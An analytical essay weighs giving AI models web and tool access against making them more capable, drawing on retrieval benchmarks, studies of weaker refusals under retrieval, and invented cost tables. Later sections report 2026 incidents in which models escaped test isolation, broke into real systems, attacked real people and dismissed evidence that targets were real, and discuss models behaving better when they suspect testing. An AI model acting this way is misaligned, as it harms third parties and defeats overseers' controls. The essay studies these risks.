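risk added by intelligence / usefulness added by intelligence > risk added by access / usefulness added by access

Nobody has measured the risks, but experiments can test whether access adds enough usefulness for a smaller model to do a larger one's work.

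DeepMind published an early test in the same month as WebGPT. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model called RETRO, which divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it searches a database for similar passages and uses them, along with the text that followed them in their original documents, to predict the next chunk. The full database held almost two trillion tokens, and a search took about ten milliseconds.

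RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 on the Pile, a large collection of varied text, with one twenty-fifth as many parameters. *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), a review, reports that RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 on 10 of the Pile's 16 datasets and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on 9.

These results measure how well a model predicts text, not how often it answers correctly or how well it plans. Retrieval also has an advantage when the test text resembles something in the database. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely matched the test documents and measured the remaining overlap. They found that RETRO gained partly by copying passages and partly by using the knowledge in them.

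The RETRO paper explains that more parameters help a model by letting it do more computation and memorise more of its training text. RETRO's database takes over much of the memorising but little of the computation. If the danger lies in reasoning and planning, this fits Christiano's argument, because a small model can look up facts without gaining much ability to scheme. But tasks that need a lot of reasoning would still need a more intelligent model.

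Recent results are consistent with that division, in that a search engine compensated well for a model's poor memory but much less well for poor searching. On SealQA's misleading questions, GPT-5-mini with search scored far above the larger GPT-5 without it and close to GPT-5 with it, though leaked answers may have helped both models. On *BrowseComp-Plus*, GPT-4.1 answered only about half as many questions as GPT-5 with the same search tool. It answered nearly all the questions when it was given the supporting pages, so it mainly lacked the skill to find those pages.

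Comparisons with bigger models can also exaggerate what a tool contributes. In the PAL experiments, Codex with an interpreter outscored Google's larger PaLM on school word problems, but Codex had already outscored PaLM without the interpreter, when it reasoned in words. The same caution applies to Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system, which beat the much larger T5-11B. The GPT-5-mini comparison isolates the effect of search better because the researchers tested both models with and without it.

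### What developers did with the tools

Christiano's trade works only if developers accept a less intelligent model once tools have made it useful enough. They might not, because retrieval also improves larger models. In RETRO's results, the benefit of retrieval stayed about the same for models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and was comparable to making the model ten times larger. A developer with a fixed performance target could therefore use a model one-tenth the size, but one who wanted the best possible system would still choose the largest model and add retrieval to it.

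OpenAI did this with WebGPT. It trained versions with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters and got its best results from the largest, which also wrote the most answers to choose from. Developers have continued to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic offered web search with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among their strongest models at the time. Some small models with tools also perform well, but they have not replaced the largest systems.

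This counts against the hope that tools would keep frontier models less intelligent. It doesn't refute Christiano's advice, because developers could have followed it and chose not to. We also can't tell from it what they would have done without tools. They might have built larger models sooner to make up for the lack of search and code. Or they might have earned less from less useful products and had less money to build models, which is closer to Habryka's view that WebGPT would raise the economic returns from AI and so speed up its development.

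## Whether the case for tools weakens as models grow more capable

Developers have kept giving tools to their most capable models, so the balance between the benefits and dangers of access could change with each new model. Nakano and colleagues thought WebGPT posed very little risk because it was far from capable of getting around the limits of its browser. But they wrote that the "burden of proof of safety" for giving models web access should rise with the models' capabilities, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests, which are traps that would reveal early if a model was exploiting its access.

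### Weighing avoided errors against harmful acts

Access lowers expected harm when

errors avoided × cost of an error > added chance of a harmful act × damage it does

Suppose that an error costs 1 unit and a harmful act costs 10,000. The table compares two invented models, each doing 1,000 tasks.

| | Errors without access | Errors with access | Added chance of a harmful act, per task | Access saves | Access costs |
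|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 60% | 30% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 10 |
| More capable model | 10% | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 100 |

Tool access prevents 300 errors by the less capable model and adds an average of 0.001 harmful acts, which count as 10 units of harm. It also halves the more capable model's errors, but that prevents only 50 units of harm, while the added danger amounts to 100 units. Only the less capable model should therefore have access.

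The result reverses only if both changes occur. If only the savings had shrunk, access would prevent 50 units of loss and cause 10, and if only the danger had grown, it would prevent 300 and cause 100. Each error may also do more damage as people trust better models with more important work. If each error caused 3 units of loss, access would prevent 150 units for the more capable model and be worthwhile again.

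A developer can also use the inequality to estimate how much testing would justify access. Access breaks even when the added chance of a harmful act is about one in 33,000 per task for the less capable model and one in 200,000 for the more capable one. To be 95% confident that the chance is below that limit, a developer would need about 100,000 consecutive test tasks without a harmful act for the less capable model and about 600,000 for the more capable one. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way in both.

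### Whether tools help capable models less

A tool can remove only the errors a model would otherwise make, so its maximum benefit shrinks as the model improves. On SimpleQA, where the highest meaningful score is about 97%, search could add up to 73 points to o4-mini's score without search, but only 26 to Gemini 3 Pro's. Python also adds fewer points on word problems as models get better at arithmetic.

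Error rates for everyday ChatGPT prompts also suggest that browsing helps less as models improve, if the tentative matching of the figures with and without browsing is right. Browsing lowered the error rate by 9.5 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 5.1 points for GPT-5.2, so the decline wasn't steady.

But the gains have not disappeared. In *CMASS*, a large fixed corpus removed more than half of the failures of GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model.

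The benefit of search has grown on questions whose answers are hard to find. On SealQA, built-in search helped GPT-5 far more than GPT-4.1, though leaked answers may explain part of the difference. A better model can write better queries and recognise misleading pages, so it gets more from the same search engine. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues similarly found that the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3 without a browser. Some of that rise probably came from selection, because each answer was the best of four for the smallest version of WebGPT and the best of 64 for the largest.

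Training can't give a model facts that didn't exist when the training ended, such as those in *LiveBrowseComp*. However capable models become, they will need live search to answer questions about such facts, unless developers retrain them continuously.

Search can make answers worse for a model that is already accurate, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in the estimation experiment. But people also tend to give better models harder work, which keeps errors common. In HALLUHARD, for example, more than half of the claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 failed without search. The fall from 60% to 10% in the invented example is therefore realistic for a fixed set of questions, but perhaps not for the work people give to models.

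### What retrieval does to refusals

Retrieval can lead models to answer harmful requests they were trained to refuse, such as requests for help with a crime. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from a stored copy of Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

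Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

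Models sometimes used harmless documents to write harmful text. For example, one used a document about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Models also added harmful details from their own weights, even though the prompt told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse a direct question but doesn't carry over to summarising sources. The prompts with and without retrieval were worded differently, so their experiment can't fully separate the effect of the documents from that of the instructions.

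In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with random documents. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents included the answer. With on-topic documents that lacked it, two models gave more harmful answers than they did without documents, and three gave about as many or fewer. The models gave the fewest harmful answers with random documents, so longer input alone doesn't make models unsafe. But a model may give fewer harmful answers because it can't find them in its documents, rather than because it refuses more often.

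In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia with web search by measuring how often agents built from five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused harmful requests. The table averages the five models' refusal rates on two sets of requests.

| | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search | Web search with a safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 97% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
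| Second set | 84% | 63% | 61% | 70% |

Nearly all of the drop in refusals came with access to Wikipedia alone, although Yu and colleagues conclude that refusals fall as access broadens. Cutting these agents off from the internet but leaving them a stored encyclopedia would probably have left most of the problem in place. Safety prompts recovered about two-fifths of the lost refusals, though the researchers describe them as a failure. As in the earlier experiment, retrieval wasn't the only change, since the agent software also added instructions.

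A model can become more accurate and less safe at the same time. In the same study, access to Wikipedia raised the average quality of one Llama model's answers to ordinary questions from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5, but its refusal rate on the second set of harmful requests fell from 82% to 65%. Changes in accuracy also don't reliably indicate whether safety has declined. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared agents built for scientific work with their underlying models and found that safety declined both in agents that had become more accurate on hard science questions and in agents that had become less accurate.

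There is little evidence that this danger grows with capability. With safe documents, Llama-3-70B gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than Llama-3-8B. In the older Llama-2 family, the rate was 2.7% for the large model and 7.8% for the small one. Indira Saravanan and Fraser likewise found that models that were better at harmless retrieval tended to give fewer harmful answers when the answer was in the documents. With only five models, though, a correlation that strong would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

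A weak model can also look safer than it is. In An and colleagues' test, Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers with retrieval, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions and got only 42.5% of them right. A better version of such a model that used its retrieved documents properly might give more harmful answers.

Retrieval's effect on total harm depends on how often people make harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, retrieval would add about nine unsafe answers per million requests for Llama-3-8B, and it would prevent far more ordinary errors than that. Weaker refusals therefore matter most where a single unsafe answer could do great damage.

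### Harmful acts by models with access

An AI agent can also do damage that no user asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's models got out of a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In a separate test that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access. The agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

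The rate of 10 in 122 doesn't estimate the chance of a harmful act in ordinary use, so it can't be used that way in the inequality. AISI had given the agents a hacking task and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI had also intentionally reduced its models' safeguards. A chatbot that looks up a drug dose works under very different conditions, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

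Still, GPT-3 could not have carried out either series of actions, no matter what access it had. AISI's explanation of its mistake closely matches the WebGPT developers' warning. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI is also restricting internet access and building more isolated test environments.

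AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download software and so that the test would resemble a real attack. Neither purpose required access to the whole internet for every task, and AISI is now building controls that can allow some connections and block others. A developer can likewise apply the inequality to each level of access separately. Suppose a fixed corpus saved the more capable invented model 30 of the 50 units that full access saves, and added a danger worth 5. The corpus would then have a net gain of 25 units, which is better than no access and better than full access, which has a net loss of 50.

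### Why isolation may matter most at middling capability

The inequality so far assumes that isolation works, but a sufficiently capable model might escape. The harm that isolation prevents is then

chance of a harmful act with access × damage × (1 − chance of escape)

Isolating a weak model prevents little harm, because the model has little chance of doing serious damage. A very capable model could do great damage but might also escape. Models between these two levels can do damage but can't escape, and Hilton also thought there could be such a period. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 tasks, again assuming 10,000 units of damage per harmful act. The chance of escape applies to the cases in which the model would have done harm with access.

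| | Chance of a harmful act with access, per task | Chance of escape | Expected harm with access | Expected harm in isolation | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Middling model | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Very capable model | 1 in 5,000 | 90% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

If isolation caused extra errors worth 50 units in each case, isolating the weak model would be a mistake, while isolating the middling one would clearly be worthwhile. Isolating the very capable model would also be worthwhile, but most of the danger would remain. Bostrom feared that developers would make the mistake of treating such a model as safe because it was isolated.

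This peak in the middle appears only if the chance of escape rises fast enough to outweigh the growth in danger. If the very capable model had a one in 500 chance of a harmful act, isolating it would prevent 2,000 units of harm, more than isolating the middling model would, even though it would escape nine times out of ten.

How capable a model must be to escape also depends on how well people have isolated it. In the Hugging Face incident, recent models defeated one flawed set of controls, but stronger controls might have held. Anthropic described four other incidents in which Claude models from the same year gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A configuration mistake had given those models internet access, and the company believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

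### How training changes the danger

A model's conduct depends on its training as well as its abilities, and the argument that danger rises with capability leaves out training. Claude Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the July test. When AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario with several models, newer Claude models attacked less often.

Anthropic found a similar difference when it recreated one of its own incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company also found that more alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, reduced the tendency to explain away evidence that the systems under attack were real, which was one of the faults behind the incident.

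These results are good evidence against the simple rule that more capable models behave worse. But the newer models in AISI's replays also said more often that they were being tested, and a model might behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

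Suspicion can also make a model behave worse if the model decides that no real person will be harmed. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the results mean for real systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that such statements excuse the behaviour. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

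Even a real improvement in conduct may not lower the danger. The chance that a model causes harm is the chance that it attempts a harmful act multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Training that cuts attempts from 80% to 30% still leaves the danger higher if the newer model is more than about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Greater damage per success would have the same effect. In the July test, AISI noted that in several cases only people's vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding, and a more capable agent might have got past them.

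METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

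In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The more of that research models can do, the sooner their successors may outgrow the limits that have kept the risk low. If METR is right, the low risk is a poor guide to the next generation of models, and developers may not have long to collect the much better evidence about conduct that they will need before giving those models the same access.
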